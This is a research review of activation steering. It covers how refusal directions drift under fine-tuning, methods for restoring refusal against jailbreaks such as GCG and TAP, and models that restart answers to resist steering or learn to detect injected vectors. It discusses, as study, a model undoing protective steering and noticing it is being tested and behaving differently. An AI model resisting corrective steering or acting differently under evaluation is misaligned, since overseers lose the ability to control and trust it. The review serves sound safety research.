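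In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one per layer, that improve a model's maths. To test whether the vectors transfer, they moved them between the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of the same model. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model, and 0 means they didn't help.

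| Vectors moved from → to | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base → maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct → maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Maths → instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors from a base model kept more than half of their effect in the instruction-tuned model, which fits the earlier finding by Panickssery and colleagues that base-model vectors could steer Llama 2 Chat. Vectors from the instruction-tuned model kept less than 40% of their effect in the base model. Rotation alone can't explain this difference, because the angle between two directions is the same for both transfers. The worst result came from the maths version of Qwen2.5 7B, whose vectors worked fairly well in the base model but made the instruct model worse at maths than it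 was with no vectors.

Some of the transfer may have a shallow cause. In a separate experiment, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector that favours an opening word should transfer between models with the same vocabulary, even if their deeper representations differ.

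### How far does the refusal direction drift?

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction during fine-tuning. They trained chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general instructions. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

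The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. In the two Llama models, the drift tended to be larger in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers, though the late layers also drifted strongly.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both rotation and length in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last two columns are calculated from the others using trigonometry.

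| Model | Cosine with original | Length of refusal vector | Old vector's push along new direction | Old vector's sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.737 | 2.89 → 2.08 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.891 | 2.77 → 2.43 | 2.47 | 1.26 |

The rotation and the shrinkage happen to offset each other. In Mistral, the old vector pushes the activation 2.13 along the new direction, close to the new vector's length of 2.08. At the same strength, the old vector would therefore move the model about as far toward refusal as a new one, but it would also push the activation a long way perpendicular to the new direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't steer with the old vectors, so it's unclear how much this extra push would matter.

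Small amounts of drift can be sampling noise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that refusal directions computed from small random subsets of prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction. Nguyen and colleagues found cosines above 0.9 when they resampled their prompts, except in the early and middle layers of their trained Qwen3 models, where the cosine was 0.7 to 0.8. Mistral's cosine of 0.737 therefore probably reflects real drift. The drift in Qwen2's middle layers is harder to interpret without a similar check on that model.

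### Does the old direction still separate harmful requests?

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, took directions from eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. (This is not the Cao group that studied emergent misalignment.) The fine-tuning data were all harmless, but 84 of the versions had a rate of compliance with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's.

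They measured how well each old direction still separated harmful from harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group. The refusal direction, taken from the last token before the answer begins, kept a median of 43% of its separation in models whose refusals had weakened and 88% in the others. A direction taken from the last token of the request, which tracks whether the request is harmful, kept all of its separation in both sets of models. How well an old vector holds up can therefore depend on which token it came from.

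The change came early, as in the study by Du and colleagues. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusal, a linear classifier fitted to the original model kept only half of its separation after 25 of the 200 training steps, and 45% at the end.

This test only measured how well the old direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the activations, and a direction that separates them poorly may still steer well. In the models with weakened refusal, the activations for harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had not moved. Steering along the old direction could move the harmful requests back, but adding the same amount for every request might also make the model refuse many harmless ones.

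### Holding the direction in place during training

Du and colleagues tried to prevent the drift with a method called ProCon, short for projection constraint. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ |r·x_now − r·x_start|

Here r is the original refusal direction at a given layer, and x is the activation for a token in a training answer, measured both now and before training began. The sum covers every layer and every answer token. If a token's component along r was 2.0 before training and is now 1.4, the change adds 0.6λ to the loss. Changes at right angles to r add no penalty.

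A light penalty (λ of 0.1 or 0.2) improved safety without hurting task performance much. A strong penalty (λ of 1 or 2) improved safety more, but the models learned less of the task. Since most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues applied the strong penalty for a few passes as a warm-up and then trained normally. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, because ordinary training data contain few harmful requests and so cover only one side of the refusal direction.

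The table shows the average ASR over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, followed by accuracy on 500 reasoning problems.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
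| Strong penalty as warm-up | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Warm-up plus safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The full method removed most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. Safety examples without the penalty lowered Llama 2's ASR only to 35.3%, so the penalty clearly contributed there. Du and colleagues didn't report results with safety examples alone for the other two models. The warm-up lengthens training by about four passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, or roughly half that with safety examples. The ASR counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings also improved greatly.

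Du and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the drift in all three models, and they argue that drift is one cause of the lost safety. However, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show that a model can keep its old refusal direction and still be unsafe. With a training method that kept Mistral's outputs close to the original's, the refusal direction barely changed (a cosine of 0.976), and the model still answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Another method, which trained the model on example refusals, rotated the direction much further (0.718) and cut the rate to 1.0%. The original Mistral already answered 52.1% of these requests, so the preserved direction came from a model that often failed to refuse.

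Other constraints protect more than one direction. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) freezes the model's weights, trains small edits to its activations, and penalises any part of an edit that falls within a group of refusal directions. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.5% of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark with ordinary LoRA training, compared with 0.9% with RefusalGuard. But accuracy on maths problems was lower with RefusalGuard, at 67% against 76% with LoRA.

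Fine-tuning on harmful data can also move the direction that tracks harmfulness, which Cao and colleagues' harmless data left intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that this direction rotated by an average of 54.4° (a cosine of 0.58) after harmful fine-tuning without a defence. A defence applied during training reduced the rotation to 20.4° (a cosine of 0.94).

None of these studies of constrained training tested whether the original vector could still steer the resulting model. A smaller rotation makes that more likely, but later layers could respond to the vector differently.

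### Restoring refusal with the old direction

If fine-tuning has already weakened refusal, the original model's direction can help restore it. Chhabra and colleagues do this with SPECTRA, a weight edit that needs no further training. They first tested which direction to use and where to apply it on a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data. In these tests, they amplified the direction in one layer's output matrices, using the same kind of scaling edit as in the brevity example.

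The table gives attack success rates in percent. The decoding attack changes how the model samples tokens, and GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

| Refusal direction from | Applied at | Direct requests | Decoding attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Original model | New layer (13) | 0 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Original model | Old layer (14) | 1 | 11.6 | 20 |
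| Fine-tuned model | New layer (13) | 0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| Fine-tuned model | Old layer (14) | 1 | 18.6 | 27 |

The original direction worked best when used at the layer where the search had found refusal in the fine-tuned model. In the fine-tuned model, layer 13 added about a quarter less along the refusal directions than it had in the original model. This loss came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to layer 13's own weights. The edit made up for the weaker signal.

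Signal loss doesn't explain why the old direction worked better, because both directions had lost about the same amount. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the old direction's advantage to selectivity. At the last token of the prompt, editing along the old direction affected harmful requests much more than harmless ones, while editing along the new direction affected both almost equally. But the old direction also came from that last token, while the new one came from four tokens earlier. A new direction taken from the last token might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show that old directions are better in general.

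The full method limits the edit to part of the matrix:

W′ = W + a·r rᵀΠW

Here r is the original model's refusal direction and a is the strength. The matrix Π keeps the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests and discards the rest. A harmless request should have less of its output in that part, so the edit should affect it less. Π keeps between half and three quarters of the possible dimensions, so it isn't a very narrow filter.

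| Fine-tuned model | GCG | Decoding attack | GPTFuzz | TAP | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31 → 6 | 18.4 → 9.6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 29.0 → 29.0 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
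| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 49.2 → 16.0 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

GPTFuzz and TAP are automated attacks that generate and refine jailbreak prompts. The edit worked very well against them on Gemma, although TAP succeeded slightly more often after financial training. The legal and financial versions of Llama remained vulnerable to GCG. General ability mostly changed little, but the financial version of Gemma lost five points on a reading test.

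The edit changed the false refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while adding a refusal vector as a constant offset raised it by 94 points on average. However, ordinary instructions are an easy test, and harmless questions that sound dangerous would better show whether the edit separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Should a developer recompute the vector or constrain training?

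Recomputing a vector takes little data or compute. Chhabra and colleagues used 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find and validate each refusal direction, with no training. The developer needs access to the model's activations and suitable contrasting examples, and should search again for the best layer, token position and strength.

A vector recomputed on the retrained model reflects whatever that model has lost. If the model now rarely refuses, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may contain little refusal to amplify. When Cao and colleagues fitted new classifiers to models with weakened refusal, the new classifiers recovered more of the original separation than the old ones did (67% versus 38%), but not all of it.

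A new direction can separate the prompts and still have little effect on refusal. After Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama 3 with example refusals mixed in, it refused every harmful request in one test. Removing its newly computed refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. They kept the layer and token position fixed, so a better direction may have existed at another layer or position. Either way, a developer can't assume a recomputed vector works without steering the model and checking its answers.

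Recomputing the vector repeatedly during training is even harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried this, but the vector was very unstable and often could not both induce and suppress refusal, so the paper used one computed in advance.

Constraining training avoids some of these problems, but only the person doing the fine-tuning can do it, and they must decide beforehand which behaviours to protect. A penalty on the refusal direction does not specifically protect a brevity or honesty vector. Constraining training also makes most sense when the original behaviour is worth keeping, which was doubtful for Mistral.

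Someone who downloads an already fine-tuned model can usually only recompute the steering vector, not reuse an old one. If the original model is also available, its vector is worth testing alongside the new one, especially when the aim is to restore a behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened.

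## Can a model resist steering while it is answering?

Some models occasionally recover from steering partway through an answer, while the vector is still applied and the weights are unchanged. In the best-documented case, Llama-3.3-70B dropped an irrelevant topic and returned to the question in 3.8% of steered answers. Training can also teach a model to report that it has been steered, but the models trained this way became easier to steer.

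### Restarting in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, and steered each answer toward an unrelated topic. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, often with recognisable meanings. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question.

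In one trial, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model started explaining standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, a law of optics, so the steering vector was still having an effect.

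The judge counted a restart only when the model announced one in words like these. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, which gives the 3.8% figure. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused them.

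It is harder to say why the 70-billion-parameter model stood out. McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41% of the way through its layers and the others at 48% to 62%. They chose its layer partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which to correct the disturbance. The judge also missed responses in which a model drifted back to the question without saying so.

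The effect doesn't seem to depend on autoencoder features. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with vectors built from random Wikipedia articles, the model recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers.

### What triggers a restart?

A steered model might restart its answer because it detects the disturbance internally or because it reads its own off-topic words. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2% to 3% when it was steered on the same questions. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even when there is no steering vector to detect.

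Steering also made the restarts less successful. About 95% of them improved the answer without steering, and only about 50% with it.

After a restart, the model often stays on topic even though the vector is still pushing it away. It might just be following its own recent words. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring how relevant the text was under steering. The average score was 8.7 when the model started without an opening, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic opening supplied by the researchers, and 54.5 for the text it wrote after its own restart.

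Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from some internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of it, because the restart had improved the answer in all 447 cases, while the comparison texts included both good and bad continuations.

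Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce it. But most restarts still occurred, and only about half of the 26 features were clearly more active on off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing the features lowered successful recoveries from 12 (5.0%) to 9 (3.8%), too few to confirm the effect.

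### Can prompting or training improve recovery?

A prompt can make a model restart its answer much more often. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the prompt, so the increase in recoveries came from more attempts.

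Fine-tuning had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that began off-topic, admitted the mistake and then answered the question properly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these with LoRA, skipping the off-topic part so that the model learned only the admission and the correction. The more of these examples they mixed into the training data, the more often the model restarted under steering. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, even though the training examples used the same 38 questions as the test.

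The model had learned to imitate self-correction without becoming better at overcoming the vector. This isn't surprising, because no vector was active during training, so the model could reproduce every example without working against one. The vector may also limit how good a second attempt can be, however well the model has learned to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training recipe on one small model, and they suggest that training with steering active might work better.

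### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations and, if so, to name the concept. Some examples contained random noise or no vector, and for these the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. Half of the training data was general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, included to preserve the models' other abilities.

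There is a statistical reason to expect detection to be possible. If activations vary from prompt to prompt in a roughly bell-shaped way, the ease of detecting a vector v at strength α depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations normally vary. In the simplest case, the square root is the vector's length divided by the normal spread of activations in its direction. With a length of 3 and a spread of 2, the ratio is 1.5 at a strength of α = 1 and 3 at α = 2. Detection should therefore improve sharply over a narrow range of strengths. It did in Gemma 2 9B, which detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

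The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training data and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none. But the ability they learned was fairly specific. Gemma almost never detected vectors of the same length that pointed in directions unlike those used in training.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether detection helped the models resist by steering five of them toward a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions.

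| Model | Vectors detected, before → after training | Steered wrong answers, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

Every model gave the wrong answer more often after training. The table probably exaggerates the increase, because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. Still, nothing in these results suggests that detection helped.

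Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain this by tracing how Gemma detects a vector. Over the later layers, the disturbance from each vector gradually rotates toward one shared direction, which makes the model report an injection. This process does not subtract the original vector or reduce its effect on the answer. The training rewarded accurate reports but not correct answers given under steering.

### The safety cost of detection training

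Detection training also weakened refusal. Without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original model. Steering toward compliance also affected the trained model more, raising its compliance rate by up to 32 percentage points, compared with 18 for the original.

The general instruction data didn't prevent this or fully protect other abilities. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the size of the LoRA update raised accuracy to 78.1% but reduced detection from 95% to 43%.

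Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the lost refusals to fine-tuning that overwrote part of the safety training. That is plausible, since Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. But the study compared the trained model only with the original, not with a third model trained on the general data alone, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from learning to detect steering and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. Other researchers have pursued a different goal, training models to keep refusing while their activations are disturbed.

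### Does preference training help models notice steering?

Some models can detect injected vectors without being trained to, and preference training seems to be part of the reason. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared published checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The base and SFT versions often claimed to detect a vector when there was none. The DPO version was the first to give almost no false alarms while still detecting some real vectors.

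The researchers then trained the SFT version further. After DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, but after SFT on only the preferred answers from the same kind of data, it was 13.5 points below. The comparison between preferred and rejected answers therefore mattered more than the preferred answers themselves. The subject of the data mattered little, so the effect isn't specific to safety examples.

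Refusal training may also discourage models from reporting what they detect. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. According to the paper, this is because chat models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and this denial uses some of the same machinery as refusal. The paper connects this to the loss of refusals in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models, although ordinary damage from fine-tuning would also explain that loss.

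Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to introspection. Shiller (2026) repeated the experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy" and argued that other factors could explain much of the apparent self-knowledge. There is little evidence so far that detecting steering changes a model's answer, which is the more practical issue for steering.

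### Written reasoning can work against steering

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this text can keep a model refusing even when it is steered toward compliance. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept the reasoning it had written beforehand, it complied with 39% of the requests. With the reasoning removed, it complied with 70%.

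They conclude that the reasoning reinforces refusal. But they don't report how often the model complied when its reasoning was removed without steering, so some of the difference may come from the missing reasoning alone.

The protection also depended on the model having written its reasoning before steering began. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, compliance rose to 94%. When the researchers kept that reasoning but turned steering off, compliance was still 48%. Inference-time steering is usually on from the start, so it would normally change the reasoning as well as the answer.

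Reasoning models may be harder to steer in other ways too. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* tested steering on questions with a tempting wrong answer. The study reports that steering changed how often a Llama model chose the tempting answer by 37.5 percentage points, but the same kind of steering changed a reasoning-distilled model's rate by only about 5 points, with no consistent trend. The steering strengths were not adjusted to each model's activations, so the reasoning-distilled model may simply have been steered more weakly.

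### Do larger models resist more?

Steering can also lose its effect silently, as later layers dilute it. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 toward and away from refusal, and found that the effect shrank as the models grew. They fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

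y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so this fit is weak evidence about other model sizes. Nearly all of the drop comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Steering away from refusal worked better than steering toward it at every model size. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that RLHF had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. If so, safety training limits how much safety steering can add, without the model actively resisting. They tested only refusal.

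Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Pythia, a family of small research models. Steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion. Models do seem to get better at detecting steering as they become more capable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best.

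The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the useful range of steering strengths could eventually disappear, because a weak vector will let the model recover and a strong one will make it incoherent. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Commenters objected that this was the simplest form of steering and that better methods might still work on larger models. The author also suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. That would make false facts unusually hard to induce, so the experiment would be weaker evidence about steering in general.

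### Resistance to hostile and protective steering

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could help or harm safety. A model that recovers from steering might withstand an attempt to disable its refusals, but it might also undo steering meant to make it more honest or cautious, because it has no way to distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering.

Developers use steering for safety. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) used it to make a model that recognised tests behave as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic announced that it would sometimes steer Claude Fable 5, without telling the user, to keep it from helping to develop frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company dropped this plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism, and replaced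 it with a visible fallback to another model.

The resistance measured so far is a weak guide to how well models would resist safety vectors, which are mostly abstract. McKenzie and colleagues steered models toward concrete, irrelevant topics, and even Llama-3.3-70B failed to recover openly in about 96% of steered answers. They deliberately left out abstract features, including one about politely rejecting a user's request, because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal.

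When steering affects whether a model refuses, the text also contains less that could trigger a restart. A refusal and a harmful answer are both on topic, unlike body positions in an explanation of probability. A safety-trained model might still recognise a harmful answer as a mistake, but smaller models often don't, as Stickland and colleagues' prefilling attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat showed. McKenzie and colleagues list steering toward harmful content and honesty among the cases that still need testing.

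Even if a model doesn't resist steering, detecting it during a safety test might lead the model to infer that it is being tested and behave differently. How often this could happen varies a lot with the vector. In a small experiment on Gemma 3 27B, *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* found that almost every setting that clearly brought garlic into the model's answers also led it to report an injection more than 90% of the time. For silk, one setting had a similarly clear effect but the model never reported an injection, though a model may detect a vector without saying so.

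## What happens when steering is switched on during training?

Training tends to compensate for a steering vector that stays on throughout. If the vector supplies some of an unwanted trait, training builds less of it into the weights, so the model shows less of the trait once the developer removes the vector. Preventative steering relies on this effect. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on data chosen to instil a bad trait. Researchers have also begun to steer models during reinforcement learning, but steering during RLHF is almost untested.

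### Why training compensates for a constant push

Suppose a single number measures how much of a trait a model shows. The weights contribute b and the steering vector adds a constant α, so the score is b + α. If the training examples have a score of 5, training reduces the squared error:

loss = (b + α − 5)²

Training can change b but not α. The slope of the loss with respect to b is 2(b + α − 5), which is zero only when b = 5 − α, so training pushes b toward that value. Removing the steering vector afterwards removes α and leaves only b. The table shows a model that starts with b = 1.

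| Steering during training | Starting score, vector on | Push on b | Final score, vector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Up | 5 |
| α = +3 | 4 | Up, but weaker | 2 |
| α = +5 | 6 | Down | 0 |
| α = −3 | −2 | Up, and stronger | 8 |

Adding a trait by steering during training leaves the model with less of it afterwards than training without steering would, and suppressing the trait leaves it with more. If the vector is strong enough to raise the trait above the training target, training lowers it, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it had before training. Suppressing a bad trait during fine-tuning achieves nothing even if the developer leaves the vector on, because the model's own level of the trait, b, rises to 8 and the total is still 5.

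The toy model is much simpler than real training. A real network can fit the data through many directions, so it may learn the trait in a way the vector doesn't affect. It could also learn to show the trait only when the vector is present. Training may stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. A real vector also changes more than one trait. In reinforcement learning there is no fixed target, because the model learns from its own answers.

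### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025, and Lambert notes that it can derive one automatically from a plain description of the trait. A model answers the same kinds of question, sometimes with instructions to show the trait and sometimes with instructions to avoid it. A judge model filters out answers that don't follow the instructions. As is usual for steering vectors, the persona vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean activation for answers that avoid it.

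A developer can subtract this vector while the model generates answers, or use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The original work tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Preventative steering suppressed these traits when the model was trained on data that would normally have produced them, such as medical answers containing mistakes, and it largely preserved accuracy on MMLU.

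In September 2025, Chen and Arditi tried a more ordinary task in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They worried that training a model to state unfamiliar facts might also make it more willing to make things up. They steered against hallucination at every layer, either during training or afterwards, and compared the two at the strengths that brought hallucination down to its baseline.

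Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. With preventative steering, the model reached 79%, whereas subtracting the vector at inference cut accuracy to 37%. Steering at inference also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering largely preserved them. The vector probably affects both how readily the model states unfamiliar facts and how often it invents facts, so subtracting it reduces both.

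Chen and Arditi also added the vectors while training on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, neither of which teaches a bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their low starting levels to about zero, as the toy model predicts, because the vector supplied more of the trait than the data contained. MMLU scores hardly changed, but they don't measure how often the model refuses.

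### Evidence from the training signal

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested whether training counteracts the vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on deliberately malicious answers, and a judge model scored the resulting model for evil from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of about 92. Preventative steering at layer 20 reduced the score to 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9.

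They then calculated which way the training examples would push the layer-20 activations. The push had an average cosine similarity with the evil direction of 0.012 without the vector and −0.021 with the vector on at a strength of 2. These values are small because most of the push concerns other aspects of the text, but the sign reversed, as in the +5 row of the toy model.

The trained weights showed the same pattern. With the vector off, the activations of the model trained with preventative steering lay 7.0 units below the original model's along the evil direction, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had moved them 5.7 units above it. Preventative steering could also reduce a trait a model already had. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on the malicious data, its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

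In the experiment, protection kept improving even at strengths where the vector raised the loss. The average loss per token fell only at strengths up to 1, and at a strength of 2 it was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without a vector. A common explanation of preventative steering does not explain this, because it holds that the vector accounts for the trait in the data, so the loss falls and less remains for the weights to learn. The toy model helps explain the result. With b = 1, its loss is lowest at α = 4, exactly where the push changes sign, and a stronger vector raises the loss while lowering the final b. In the experiment, too, the lowest loss came close to the point where the push reversed.

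Random vectors of the same length gave almost no protection, leaving 98% of the evil score, so the model hadn't just learned to be evil whenever its activations contained something unusual. But most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the test used a different system prompt, so the model had partly tied the behaviour to its training context.

To test whether the direction of the push matters, Grant and colleagues altered it directly for one pass through the data, without any steering vector:

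- Forcing the push to point away from evil lowered the score from 90.0 to 0.5.
- Forcing it to point toward evil made a model trained on normal data score 97.7, although this kind of manipulation also made answers much less coherent.
- Deleting the part of the push along the evil direction barely changed the score (89.6), so the model could learn evil by other routes.

The reversed push only partly explains why preventative steering works. Deleting that part of the push while the vector was on weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, and the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2.

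### What does preventative steering cost?

Strong preventative steering can block useful learning along with the trait. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit they wanted the model to learn. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99% of its text was in capitals, compared with 51% after preventative steering at a strength of 2. Strengths of 3 or more removed nearly all the evil behavior but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

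The protection also varied by trait and model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evil score after preventative steering was still 56. An alternative, inoculation prompting, brought it down to 1. This technique adds an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to show the trait, then removes the instruction after training. It did much less to reduce a trait that the model already had. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting.

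Hallucination was particularly hard to prevent. Preventative steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99 to 86 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3-4B. Chen and Arditi got much better results on Qwen2.5-7B, but they steered every layer instead of one and trained on new facts instead of fabricated answers. Either difference could explain the gap.

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who worked on persona vectors) report a result that seems to contradict the toy model. They fine-tuned models with a vector pointing from the models' own answers toward the reference answers in the training data, then tested them without the vector. Under the toy model, the weights should have learned less from the reference answers, but accuracy on grade-school maths was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 62.9%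 against 59.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 81.7% against 80.1% for Qwen3-4B.

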